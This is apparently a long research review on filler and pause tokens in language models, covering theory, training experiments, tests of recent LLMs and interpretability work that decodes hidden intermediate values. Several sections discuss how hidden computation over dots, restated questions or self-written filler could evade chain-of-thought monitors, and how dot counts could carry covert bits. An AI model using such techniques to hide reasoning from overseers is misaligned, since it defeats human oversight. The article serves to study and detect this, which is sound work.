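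Training on written steps carries over to dots only if the steps can be done in parallel. Pfau and colleagues also tried a chain of thought closer to the way a person might work, which adds up the first digits of a triple and goes on to the second digits only if the first total ends in zero. The triple 15, 75 and 22, for instance, passes the first check (1 + 7 + 2 = 10) and fails the second (5 + 5 + 2 = 12). In these chains, what the model writes next depends on the result of the previous step. After training on them, models failed to use dots in eight of nine runs, and the ninth model hardly needed them.

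Most written human reasoning is of this step-by-step kind, so a model is unlikely to learn to use dots just by imitating it. Pfau and colleagues left open whether ordinary text contains enough parallel structure for larger models to learn to do so. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) has since found modest gains from filler tokens in large models not trained to use them.

### What blank tokens can and cannot add

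Theorists compare transformers with circuits of logic gates. The class AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with a fixed depth, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length. The AND and OR gates can take any number of inputs. The class TC⁰ also allows threshold gates, which test whether more than a certain number of their inputs are on, so these circuits can count. Parity, the problem of deciding whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones, is in TC⁰ but not in AC⁰.

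In *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, London and Kanade prove that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve every problem in AC⁰ if it has enough pause tokens, but only some of them if it has none. Their construction assigns a pause token to each gate and each wire of a circuit that solves the problem. Two transformer layers reproduce each layer of the circuit, the first by copying values along the wires and the second by computing the gates. Without pause tokens, the transformer has too few positions to hold all the gates.

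If precision grows slowly with input length, the same construction covers all of TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal reach the same result in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* by instead giving each blank token one combination of values to check. For a statement about three inputs, such as the one in 3SUM, *n* inputs need *n*³ tokens, or 1,728 for a list of 12. The pair method needs only 66 because attention can search for the third input.

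In the TC⁰ case, London and Kanade could not prove that a transformer without pauses is less expressive, because that would require progress on a long-standing open problem about circuits. The theorems also allow very large numbers of pauses. If the number of pauses is the square of the question's length, a 1,000-token question gets a million, whereas Goyal and colleagues used at most 50.

The upper limit on what filler tokens can add is better established. A model stays within the complexity class TC⁰ even if the number of filler tokens grows as any fixed power of the input length. Most theorists believe that problems such as composing a long series of permutations or deciding whether two points in a network are connected lie outside TC⁰, but the papers here do not prove it.

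### Why trained pauses often disappoint

London and Kanade also tested whether models learn to use pauses in practice. They trained two-layer transformers on parity, and none beat chance when the final answer was the only feedback. They then taught the model what to compute at each pause: whether the string contained at least one 1, at least two, and so on. For 10110, the correct values are yes, yes, yes, no, no, which means there are three ones and the parity is odd. With these hints, the model learned parity on longer strings than it could without pauses. As with 3SUM, the model needed training on a parallel method to make use of the pauses.

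Even then, solving parity with dots depends on attention that can count. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) studies idealised transformers in which each attention head looks at only one position. To solve parity, these transformers need a number of dots that grows faster than any power of the input length, while a written chain only needs to grow in proportion to the input length.

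*Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (Vennam, Valente and colleagues, 2024) compared a similar blank token with a written chain of thought. On two-digit multiplication, a small model scored 7% with blank tokens and 92% with written steps. On GSM8K, a one-billion-parameter Llama model scored 6.3% with neither, 4.5% with blank tokens and 18.7% with written steps.

Vennam and colleagues blame the shared embedding. The same vector represents the blank token wherever it appears, so training updates from different contexts push it in different directions and cancel out. They found that the vector hardly moved from its starting value, while two separate blank tokens received much clearer signals. But they did not report whether using two tokens raised accuracy, and Goyal and colleagues got their gains with a single embedding. A simpler explanation for the GSM8K result is that Vennam and colleagues added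 the tokens only in fine-tuning, an approach that had also slightly lowered GSM8K scores in 2023.

Fine-tuning alone can work, however. In *Catch Your Breath*, Galashov, Jones and colleagues (2025) put three distinct pause tokens after every token, including each token of the model's written reasoning. A four-billion-parameter Gemma model then scored 53.2% on GSM8K, compared with 47.6% without pauses. They suggest that they succeeded where Goyal and colleagues had not because their pauses were distinct and regularly placed. This fits Vennam and colleagues' diagnosis, although the study changed several things at once.

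Galashov and colleagues also identified a flaw in standard pause training. The model has no information about how many pauses remain, so it must be ready to answer at each one and has little opportunity to plan a computation across several. They let the model output "don't know" until it is ready, and train it with a rule that rewards a correct answer at whichever step it gives one. This raised the GSM8K score only to 53.9%, so most of the improvement came from the pauses, not the new rule. On HellaSwag, the rule accounted for nearly all of a three-point gain.

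Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics*, argue that pauses change what fine-tuning does to a model, so some of the benefit may not come from extra computation when the model answers. They trained a small transformer on one set of number sequences and then on a second set. With pauses in the second stage, it learned the new set equally well and forgot far less of the first. Its loss on the old sequences rose to about 1.5, compared with about 6 without pauses.

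They then placed pauses at the ends of reasoning steps while fine-tuning models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Average scores on five mathematics tests were 1.7 to 6.3 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. More than half of the largest gain came from one small competition set, so the smaller gains are probably a better guide to the method's effect.

This account can't explain the 2023 SQuAD result, which largely disappeared when the pauses were missing at the end. But it does mean a higher score after pause training is evidence of hidden reasoning only if the gain disappears when researchers remove the pauses.

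### What a monitor would see

In the 3SUM experiments, a monitor would see a question, a row of dots and "True". The dots look the same whichever triple matched, or if none did. The monitor could tell that the model had room for unwritten work, but not what that work was. If the model chose how many dots to write, the number could carry a message, though choosing any number from 0 to 50 conveys less than six bits.

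Dots are easy to notice, but Pfau and colleagues point out that any text that takes little effort to produce could serve the same purpose, including a restatement of the question. A monitor would have little reason to suspect a model that begins by repeating the question. They tested something close to this in a second task, in which a model had to unscramble its input and count the pairs that add up to zero. The model scored 78.7% when it answered immediately, 93.6% when it repeated the scrambled input with dots in between, and 95.1% with a useful chain of thought.

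Overseers have a better chance of recovering hidden reasoning if they can access the model's internals. *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) applied the logit lens to a model trained to solve 3SUM with filler, and London and Kanade cite it as evidence that researchers can recover the missing tokens from the middle layers. A 3SUM model may be an easy case. If it learns from both written-out solutions and solutions replaced by dots, it may store the hidden sums in much the same form as the written ones. A model that had never written its intermediate results might be harder to decode.

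London and Kanade think the risk of deceptive reasoning over pause tokens is limited, because pauses help only with parallel problems and training data mostly contains sequential reasoning. This is reassuring about long, secret plans, but less so about judgements a model can make in parallel. Goyal and colleagues give the example of comparing every possible answer with every piece of evidence in a document, which a model could do across many pauses at once. An overseer might well want to know which evidence affected the answer, and the pause tokens would not show it.

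*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger result for long serial reasoning. It defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any fixed-depth circuit can reach on it. If a model's chain of thought is replaced with anything that doesn't depend on what the chain said, such as filler, accuracy cannot exceed that ceiling. The model can process all the filler tokens in a single forward pass, so they add no serial depth. The theorem applies to every standard transformer, including one trained on dots.

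He and colleagues tested small models on composing a series of permutations with 60 possible results. Models that wrote the running result after each step solved series of every length tested, up to 128 permutations, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased those steps. Models trained to answer without written steps did well on short series, but their accuracy fell sharply on longer ones. Models with more layers handled longer series before this happened.

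Erasing the chain of thought lowered the scores of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters by 52 to 82 percentage points on MATH-500 and AIME. These drops show how heavily the models rely on their chains of thought, but nobody knows how high they could score on either test after training with filler.

The theorem shows that long serial work needs a chain with content, but not that people must be able to read it.

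## Filler tokens in models never trained to use them

Most language models have had no training with pause tokens or dots, and the first experiments found that such models gained nothing from them. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a chain of thought helps because of its content or only because it gives the model more positions to compute at. If the benefit came from the extra positions, the written steps could be an unreliable guide to the model's reasoning. They replaced the chain of thought of a 175-billion-parameter assistant with dots on eight multiple-choice tests, varying the number of dots from zero to the length of the longest of 100 chains the model had written for the same question. Accuracy did not rise on any test, and it fell slightly on some.

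On most of these tests, the null result tells us little because written reasoning hardly helped either. On easy science questions, for example, the model scored 96% with or without written reasoning. The informative test is AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, where written reasoning raised the score from 28% to 43% and dots did not raise it.

*LLMs are mostly not helped by filler tokens* (Sachan, 2023) likewise found no benefit for most models, but GPT-4 gained about 10 points on GSM8K when it wrote filler, such as the letters of the alphabet, before answering. GPT-4 showed no gain or no clear trend on three other mathematical tasks.

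### Counting to 300

Two years later, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research ran larger tests on newer models, reported in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025). He used 907 fairly easy competition problems, mostly from American middle-school contests, and a set of generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations, such as (77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68)), where // means division rounded down to a whole number. The prompt contained ten examples of questions followed immediately by answers, and the model had to answer in the same way. The filler was a count, "1 2 3" and so on, placed after the question. In a second condition, the prompt stated the problem several times instead.

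The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The competition problems came with either a count to 300 or five copies of the problem, and the arithmetic problems came with either a count to 100 or ten copies.

| Model | Competition: neither | Filler | Copies | Arithmetic: neither | Filler | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2 | 51.0 | 51.2 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 59.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0 | 44.0 | 42.3 | 44.0 | 52.2 | 54.7 |
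| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 43.2 | 56.8 | 60.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.6 | 32.7 | 35.8 | 16.2 | 15.0 | 15.5 |
| GPT-4 | 16.6 | 16.9 | 16.5 | 10.5 | 10.3 | 10.8 |

The gains for the Claude and Gemini models in the table are far too large to be chance. GPT-4 gained nothing, so its improvement in 2023 may have been specific to GSM8K or to Sachan's prompts. The earliest model with a measurable gain was Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, which went from 19.2% to 21.9% when the problems were repeated. The effect had therefore existed for well over a year before Greenblatt reported it.

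Longer filler helped Opus 4.5 up to a point. On the competition problems, it scored 49.0% after a count to 30, 51.5% after a count to 1,000 and 50.2% after a count to 3,000. Dots and 300 words of placeholder Latin worked about as well as numbers. Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score rose from 53.2% to 68.3% with repeated problems but fell to 31.8% with filler. Greenblatt could not switch off the model's reasoning and marked any reply that contained reasoning as wrong, so the fall may reflect more such replies rather than worse arithmetic.

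A transformer's attention covers only earlier text, so when the model first processes a problem's opening words, it has no access to the rest of the question. Repeating the problem lets the model process those words again with the whole question available, which counting does not. This may be why Qwen3-235B gained four points from repeats on the competition problems and almost nothing from filler.

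### Chains of facts

Much of the difficulty in both test sets is arithmetic, and Greenblatt could not rule out that filler helps only with arithmetic. A second set of experiments, reported in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026), used questions that require recalling a chain of facts, each leading to the next. One three-hop question asks for the motto of the US state that was Nth to join the union, where N is the atomic number of selenium. The model has to get from selenium to 34, then to Kansas, then to "Ad astra per aspera", and its reply must begin with the motto.

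Counting to 300 as filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. Opus 4 improved from 17% to 31% on two-hop questions, but only from 5% to 7% on three-hop questions. One question was which element's atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, so lead). Gemini 3 Pro answered it correctly 20% of the time without filler and 80% of the time with it.

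The Gemini scores may be too high, because the service that ran the model might have let it reason without returning the text. Greenblatt put the chance that this had seriously inflated the scores at a bit under 10%. Replies were limited to 20 tokens, and removing that limit made little difference. Gemini also scored at or near chance on four-hop questions, which would be odd if it were writing out hidden reasoning.

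Filler helps here even though the hops come one after another and filler adds width, not serial depth. A model with enough layers for three hops can still fail often. Extra positions might let it look up the same fact several times, or keep one intermediate result separate from another. Sachan similarly guessed that a model doing addition could repeat an unreliable calculation in parallel and average out the errors.

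The collapse at four hops is consistent with a limit on depth. If Gemini's accuracy had fallen by the same proportion from three hops to four as it did from two to three, it would have scored about 19%. But the limit is not a fixed number of hops. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated them, Opus 4.5 answered more than 75% of four-hop questions correctly. Finding an entry in a table probably takes fewer layers than recalling a fact from memory.

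### When the choice of filler matters

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tried 17 kinds of filler on the open model Qwen3-235B, including Fibonacci numbers, digits of pi, lists of animals and the word "pause" repeated. Each kind was identical for every problem, so it could not contain a hint. They used three tasks with 1,000 problems each. With ten examples in the prompt, the model counted the variables in a short piece of code more accurately with all 17 kinds. None helped with arithmetic of the kind Greenblatt used, where the model got only about 11% right without filler.

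Accuracy on multiplying two four-digit numbers depended on both the filler and the prompt. In one set of runs without examples in the prompt, 13 of the 17 kinds of filler lowered accuracy. With ten examples, all 17 raised it, by an average of 2.1 points. The kinds that lowered accuracy most without examples, such as random numbers, tended to raise it most with ten. If the extra token positions were all that mattered, the choice of filler should have made much less difference.

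They then gave 13 models a count to 100 as filler. Opus 4.5 rose from 45.8% to 57.0% on arithmetic, close to Greenblatt's result, and from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplication. Several open models also improved at multiplication, including DeepSeek V3.2 by 7.3 points and Llama 4 Maverick by 5.7, but none of the seven open models gained more than 1.5 points on arithmetic. Low starting scores don't fully explain the difference in arithmetic gains, since DeepSeek V3.2 started at 34.5% and gained nothing, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at 31.5% and gained 8.7 points.

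Smaller models show a different pattern. Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, tested models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. As filler, they used spaces, line breaks, tabs, full stops, dashes and padding tokens (which software normally uses to bring inputs to equal length). The smallest model, SmolLM2, gained the most, up to 12.4 points. On the science test ARC, 64 spaces raised its score from 42.7% to 53.0%. Llama-3.1-8B gained about 2.5 points, and Qwen2.5-32B at most a fraction of a point. Spaces lowered Gemma-3-4B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by two to three points at every length tested.

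More than 64 padding tokens sharply reduced accuracy in every model except Llama, which has no separate padding token and used its end-of-text token instead. Very long filler of any kind severely reduced accuracy. Llama's ARC score was 81.1% with 512 spaces, 71.8% with 1,024 and 25.7% with 2,048, about the same as guessing among four options. Filler just before the word "Answer:" could help, but filler after it made the model likely to continue with more filler.

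Jang and colleagues also tested saved copies of OLMo-2, a 13-billion-parameter model, from different points in its training. For most of pretraining, 64 line breaks lowered its ARC score. The line breaks began to help slightly near the end of pretraining, and added about one point throughout instruction tuning.

Jang and colleagues conclude that filler gives small models capacity they otherwise lack. This seems to conflict with Greenblatt's results, in which the benefit appeared only above a certain level of ability. The two studies may be measuring different things. SmolLM2 had no solved examples to follow and was scored only on which of the letters A to D it gave the highest probability. A gap before "Answer:" could change how well a small model handles that format without helping it work out the answer. In one example, the filler positions attended to the key word in the question and to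 the correct option, but this does not show that the model used the information at those positions.

### Separating computation from prompting effects

Filler could raise a score in at least three ways. The model might use the extra positions to work on the question. The filler might change how the model answers, for example by making it write out its reasoning despite instructions not to. Or the model might respond to the wording or layout of the prompt.

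The easiest explanation to test is that the prompt's wording caused the gain. Greenblatt told the model that the filler would give it "extra space to process the problem", which might have encouraged a more careful answer. When a reader raised this, Greenblatt tried other prompts on Opus 4.5, and the results indicate that the gain comes from the tokens themselves. The model scored 45.8% when it was told to expect filler but got none, barely above the 45.2% baseline. It scored 50.4% when it got filler without an explanation, and 51.1% when the filler was described as a distraction, the same as with the original prompt.

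Filler can distort results by changing how a model answers. Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6% of multiplications right without filler but almost none after a list of animals, because it abandoned the short answer format and wrote at length. Such changes can also create false gains. When Baherwani and colleagues asked Opus 4.5 to write its own counting filler before answering arithmetic questions, it wrote out its reasoning in 61% of replies. They discarded those replies, and the rest scored 67.4%, probably because the model had answered directly mainly on the easier problems. When they started the answer for it with "Answer:", it almost never reasoned in words and scored 57% to 58%. The false gain from discarding replies was therefore nearly as large as the real gain from filler. Opus 4.6 appeared to gain 30 points from filler, but that figure is unusable because about 90% of its replies had contained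 reasoning and its provider does not allow users to start the answer for it.

Moving the filler in front of the question tests for computation more directly. The prompt is just as long and odd, but the model cannot work on the question at positions that come before it. On multiplication, repeating "pause" after the question raised Opus 4.5's score by 8.9 points, while repeating it before the question raised it by only 1.6. On arithmetic, filler after the question raised the score by 6.7 points, and filler before it lowered the score by 1.6. *Reading Between the Dots* also found no benefit from filler before the question in the open models DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. It showed, by swapping internal states between questions, that these models' answers depend on the information held at the filler positions.

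With open models, researchers can also keep the filler in place but block its attention to everything before it. Baherwani and colleagues did this with Qwen3-235B on multiplication, without examples in the prompt. Accuracy was 57.3% with no filler, 60.9% with a count as filler, and 60.7% with the count blocked from attending to the question. Almost all of the gain remained, and that part cannot have come from work on the question at the filler positions. The filler may instead have changed how the model spread its attention, or moved the answer further from the question.

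They did not repeat this test on variable counting, where Qwen's gains were more consistent. For that task, they trained a simple classifier to predict the correct answer from the model's internal state at the filler positions. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The classifier's accuracy reached 70% with animal names, which helped the model a lot, and about 55% with Fibonacci numbers, which helped little. With no filler, it was 56% at the same layer. This shows that the internal state held more information about the answer with the better filler, but not that the model used it.

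There is therefore good evidence of hidden computation in Opus 4.5, because its gains depend on the filler coming after the question and barely depend on the filler's wording. The evidence is weak for Qwen3-235B's multiplication and for the small models, where nobody has ruled out a prompting effect.

### How much a monitor would miss

Filler improves accuracy far less than written reasoning does. On the competition problems, Opus 4.5 scored 45.2% without filler or written reasoning, 51.0% with filler, and 90.6% when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. The gain from filler was about an eighth of the gain from written reasoning. On the chains of facts, Opus 4.5 got 96.8% right with written reasoning, while the best three-hop score with filler was Gemini 3 Pro's 34%. Greenblatt also estimated how long each competition problem would take a strong high-school competitor. Repeating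 the problem let models that were able to benefit solve problems that would take such a competitor about 1.3 times as long, still without written reasoning.

In these tests, counting to 300 as filler adds little to what a model can already do without visible reasoning. A rise in its no-CoT capability without filler would matter more for monitoring than the few points gained from filler dots.

Forbidding dots would not help much, because other text works about as well and a model can produce its own filler. Opus 4.5 gained 10.2 points on multiplication when it wrote "pause" itself, slightly more than when software supplied the word. Greenblatt considers the score with filler more relevant for judging risk, because in practice a model will usually have some spare tokens to use. Developers who want to know whether a dangerous task requires written reasoning should therefore test the model with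 filler and repeated prompts, as well as having it answer immediately.

Baherwani and colleagues also tested whether filler could help a model follow a second instruction without visible reasoning. They told Opus 4.5 to multiply two numbers but to reply "N/A" if the product was odd. It did so for 33.5% of odd products without filler and 44.5% with it, and its multiplication did not get worse. Filler produced no significant gain on two harder rules, based on remainders after division by 3 and by 7. A product is odd only when both numbers are odd, so the model could apply the first rule by checking the last digit of each number. This shows that filler can help a model keep track of a side task, but the task was very simple and the model had no reason to conceal it.

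Attempts to strengthen the effect by training failed. After reinforcement learning on multiplication, Qwen3-235B scored 73.6% with filler and 73.2% without, a difference within the noise. Training it to imitate Opus 4.5's filler didn't make filler useful either, because the tokens don't show the useful computation that another model would need to copy. In another experiment, Baherwani and colleagues gave the model two questions at once and rewarded it for keeping its reasoning about the second short relative to its reasoning about the first. The model padded its text about the first question rather than hiding work on the second question there. Deleting the padded text did not lower its accuracy on the second question.

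## Decoding what DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 compute over dots

Researchers need access to a model's internal states to find out what it does at its filler tokens, and Anthropic does not publish the weights of Claude Opus 4.5. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) studied two models with public weights, DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 (about a trillion).

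In each of the four tasks, the model has to find a particular intermediate value on the way to its answer. Each prompt contained five solved examples with filler, then the question, the filler and the word "Answer:". The last two columns give the percentage of correct answers without filler and with the most helpful filler.

| Task | Example | Intermediate value | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
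| One-fact addition | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 35 | 54 → 72 | not reported |
| Two-fact addition | Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 74 and 6 | 21.1 → 24.1 | 27.3 → 35.6 |
| Letter position | Last letter of the capital of Haryana, an Indian state | Chandigarh | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| System of equations | bec = 50, cad = 2bec − 21; what is 2cad − 29? | 79 | 31.1 → 61.0 | 18.4 → 36.4 |

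Picking the best filler inflates these figures a little, but on the equations every length of filler produced a clear gain. Kimi K2 got an easier version of the equations, so the two models' scores on that task aren't comparable. On two-fact addition, using a count as filler changed about 9% of DeepSeek V3's answers from wrong to right, but other answers changed from right to wrong and cancelled most of the benefit, leaving only a small gain.

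Dots, numbers in order and letters in order all helped about equally on one-fact addition, but DeepSeek V3 scored about 10 points lower with scrambled numbers or letters. A third large open model, Qwen 3 480B, gained four points on letter position and did not improve on addition.

Brauer and colleagues also tested Kimi K2.5, a successor that Moonshot AI trained with reinforcement learning to reason in writing. With its written reasoning suppressed, filler raised its score from 39% to 48% on two-fact addition and from 31% to 46% on the equations. They then let it write the filler itself. In 1,300 attempts at the equations, it skipped the dots 21% of the time, wrote the wrong number of them 7% of the time and reasoned in words 1% of the time. Among the 927 attempts that followed the format, accuracy was 28.7% with no filler, 39.2% with 25 dots and 45.8% with a count to 25. Discarding the other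 attempts could have distorted these scores, as it did for Opus 4.5. However, the 45.8% with a self-written count almost exactly matches the 46% that Kimi K2.5 reached when software supplied the filler and no attempts were discarded.

### From the question to the dots to the answer

At each layer, the position that produces the answer gives 70% to 90% of its attention to the instructions and solved examples. In DeepSeek V3 without filler, the question's share peaks at 15.8% at layer 40. With filler, the question gets 3% to 4% at that layer, while ten dots get 13% and a hundred dots get 18%. The dots attend to the question and to earlier dots. Brauer and colleagues describe this as a relay, in which information from the question reaches the answer mainly through the dots.

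Attention weights show which positions information could move between, but not what that information is. To identify it, the researchers used the logit lens, which takes a vector from an earlier layer and scores tokens as if it came from the last layer.

They applied it to DeepSeek V3 on two-fact questions with ten dots, and counted how often the highest-scoring number was correct. On questions the model answered correctly, the first atomic number was easiest to read at the label "Filler:", just before the dots, where it ranked first 78.7% of the time at layer 50. The second was easiest to read at one of the dots, where it ranked first 57.8% of the time at layer 51. The sum ranked first at the answer position 88.5% of the time at layer 59. Only a couple of layers remain at that point, so reading the sum is close to reading the model's output, which makes the two separate facts the more interesting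 finding.

When DeepSeek V3 answered wrongly, both facts could usually still be decoded from the dots. Across all the dots together, they were the top two decoded numbers for 55% of wrong answers and 34% of right ones. The share is lower for right answers because the sum often takes one of the top two places. So the model usually went wrong in adding the numbers rather than recalling them. For questions about capitals, however, the city's name was harder to decode when the answer was wrong, which suggests that the model sometimes never recalled it.

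These wrong answers also show that decoding facts from the dots does not prove that the dots helped. DeepSeek V3 represented both atomic numbers at the dots on most questions, but filler raised its score by only three points.

### Swapping the contents of the dots

To test whether the model's answer depends on what is stored at the dots, Brauer and colleagues copied part of the KV cache from one question to another. For example, the target question might be "Mozart's age at death plus 93" (answer 128) and the donor question "the atomic number of silicon plus 93" (answer 107). After the model processes both, the researchers replace the keys and values at the target's dots with those from the donor's dots and leave everything else unchanged, including the target question. If the dots were only padding, the swap would not make 107 more likely.

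Across 500 such pairs with 100 dots each, the donor's answer rose from about 96th place to 11th among the model's candidates for the next token. The model gave the donor's answer 13% of the time, and 22% of the time for pairs in which it had originally got the donor question right and the target question wrong. The dots therefore influence the answer but don't fully determine it, as one would expect when the model can still read the original question.

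On the equations, where the dots hold a calculated value rather than a recalled fact, the swap raised the donor's answer from 236th place to 15th. It changed the model's answer 34.7% of the time but produced the donor's answer only 6.4% of the time. When the swap changed the answer, it usually disrupted the calculation rather than redirecting it to the donor's result.

A more precise version of the experiment links the logit-lens readings to the answer. Brauer and colleagues used two-fact questions that differed only in the first element, with 50 dots, and picked out the 12 positions (of 53, counting the label) where the lens most often found that element's atomic number. Swapping all 53 positions moved the donor's answer up 70 places, swapping only those 12 moved it up 65, and swapping the other 41 moved it up 12. The same experiment on the second element gave a similar result. This is the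 best evidence in the study because the logit lens could in principle detect information that the model never uses, but here the positions where it most often found each number produced most of the effect on the answer.

Qwen3-235B may work differently, with the effect spread over the whole filler. On the variable-counting task, where animal names helped it far more than Fibonacci numbers, Baherwani and colleagues copied internal states from a run with animal names into a run with Fibonacci numbers. Copying in the first 30 or so layers recovered over 90% of the difference in accuracy, but copying at any single position was not enough. Part of this result is unsurprising, because copying the states at the lowest layers is nearly the same as replacing the words. Fifty tokens of animal names followed by fifty of Fibonacci numbers kept most of the benefit, while the reverse order did worse than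 Fibonacci numbers alone.

### Recovering 77, 35 and 112

All these readings relied on knowing which number to look for. An overseer wouldn't know this, so Brauer and colleagues built a pipeline that starts from the internal states alone.

Their opening example has the intermediate values 77 and 35 and the answer 112. Iridium is element 77 and bromine is element 35, so a question with these values asks for the sum of their atomic numbers. Without filler, the model gets it wrong. With filler, it answers 112, and nothing in the text shows how. The pipeline then works in four steps:

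1. It records the residual stream at every layer and every filler position. Each recorded state is a list of about 7,000 numbers.
2. It applies the logit lens to the states in the upper half of the network, which gives a probability for each token in the vocabulary. From this it subtracts the token's average probability at the same layer and position over all the questions in the set. Suppose that at one dot the token "Answer" gets 20% on every question, while "77" gets 8% on this question and 1% on average. After the subtraction, "Answer" scores nothing and "77" scores 7 points. (These percentages are invented for illustration.)
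3. It adds up each token's scores over all the layers and positions and keeps the 50 highest. The number 77 will typically score well at the start of the filler and 35 further along, so both can make the list.
4. It gives the list to another language model, the judge, which has to name the two numbers. The judge sees neither the question nor the answer.

In one of the lists that the study's judge works from, the ten highest entries include the Chinese character for boron, "Neptune", "Np", "93", "5" and "Californ", along with irrelevant entries such as "filler" and a full stop. Boron is element 5 and neptunium is element 93. Their sum is 98, the atomic number of californium, so the list seems to contain the answer too, as an element's name.

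The table shows how often the pipeline found the intermediate value on questions the model had answered correctly. The pipeline succeeded if the value was among the top two candidates or, for two-fact addition, if the top two candidates were the two atomic numbers. The judges were Claude Haiku 4.5 and the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Task | Model | No judge | Haiku | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
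| One-fact addition | DeepSeek V3 | 84.8 | 89.3 | 94.3 |
| Two-fact addition | DeepSeek V3 | 35.2 | 51.1 | 82.3 |
| Two-fact addition | Kimi K2 | 74.1 | 75.7 | 90.0 |
| Letter position | DeepSeek V3 | 66.9 | 85.9 | 92.7 |
| Letter position | Kimi K2 | 62.4 | 83.9 | 90.2 |
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 82.1 | 82.6 | 82.6 |

On Kimi K2.5, the pipeline found both atomic numbers 80.6% of the time without a judge, so training in written reasoning doesn't seem to have made these hidden sums harder to read. When DeepSeek V3's top two numbers didn't include both atomic numbers, the highest-ranked numbers almost always included the sum or a value within 1 of an atomic number.

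On the equations, the pipeline often recovered more than the one value that was scored. In the example in the first table, the model starts from 50 and has to compute 100, 79, 158 and finally 129. Across all such questions, the second computed value (79 in the example) was among the top five numbers 95% of the time, the third (158) 86% and the first (100) 42%. But the list doesn't show how the numbers are related, so an overseer who saw 79, 158 and 129 would still have to work out that the model had doubled 79 and then subtracted 29.

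### Is the judge guessing?

A judge that knows chemistry might produce plausible atomic numbers from very little information. To test this, Brauer and colleagues gave the judge the list from a different question in the same set. With ten dots as filler, Sonnet's success rate on two-fact addition fell from 82.4% to zero for DeepSeek V3 and from 86.7% to zero for Kimi K2. The judge therefore uses information specific to the question.

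Two further tests examined which part of the list Sonnet, the judge, uses. With only the numbers left in, Sonnet found both atomic numbers for DeepSeek V3 36.4% of the time, about as often as taking the top two numbers would. With the words left in and the two correct numbers replaced by random ones, it found them 39.2% of the time. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the judge chooses among numbers already in the list and doesn't generate them. The second test only partly supports this, because in those 39.2% of cases the judge named numbers that had been removed from the list, presumably by working them out from element names such as "boron" (element 5).

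This hardly matters to an overseer, because the names also came from the model's internal states, but it does matter for predicting how well the method will work elsewhere. The judge added almost nothing on the equations, where nonsense variable names and random numbers gave it no context to use.

The subtraction in the second step can hurt when the filler contains digits. With dots as filler, it raised Sonnet's success rate on DeepSeek V3's two-fact questions from 73.8% to 82.4%. With a count, it made Haiku less likely to include both numbers in its ten best guesses, because digits then appear in the average and the subtraction removes some of the useful ones.

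Other technical choices seem to matter less. Most of the work on internal states used models with weights compressed to four bits, but a less compressed DeepSeek V3 gave nearly the same results. So did the Jacobian lens, a different tool that reads a state by its average effect on later layers.

### Dots compared with written steps

Brauer and colleagues also compared where DeepSeek V3 holds each step of an equation problem when it answers immediately, when it has 25 dots and when it writes out its reasoning. They used 500 problems for each condition.

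When the model answers immediately, it does the whole calculation at the answer position, and later steps become readable at higher layers. With dots, the steps become readable in the same order from lower layers to higher ones, but across many positions. With written reasoning, each value becomes readable just before the model writes it.

Calculation over dots thus looks like an ordinary forward pass spread over more positions. The evidence is a visual comparison on one task, but it fits the theory that filler adds no serial depth. As with Greenblatt's chains of facts, the extra positions may help by keeping values separate, since the prompts also define variables that aren't needed for the answer.

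### Beyond clean numbers

The intermediate values in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 were readable even though these models, unlike the small 3SUM model in *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had not learned their tasks with filler.

But the tasks suit the method, because each intermediate value is a number or a name that a few tokens can express, and the logit lens can show only what resembles a token. The judge also gets help that an overseer might not have. On the addition tasks, it is told to look for numbers and how many to find. The subtraction requires a batch of similar questions with filler in the same places, whereas an overseer may have only one suspicious transcript. However, a real overseer could show the judge the question and the model's answer, which Brauer and colleagues withheld to make the test harder.

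Overseers will often want to know about something less clear-cut than a number, such as whether the model is relying on a hint it shouldn't use. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tried to detect this in one-billion-parameter models, some of which reason in internal vectors instead of words. They added a sentence suggesting the answer, and counted a model as relying on the hint if its answer changed to match. A classifier trained on the internal states at the answer was the most consistent detector across tasks. Monitors trained to read text decoded from the internal vectors did as well on arithmetic, but not on common-sense questions. In arithmetic, a monitor can detect reliance on the hint when the reasoning leads to one number and the model answers with another. A common-sense answer can follow from many lines of reasoning,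 so there may be no such mismatch.

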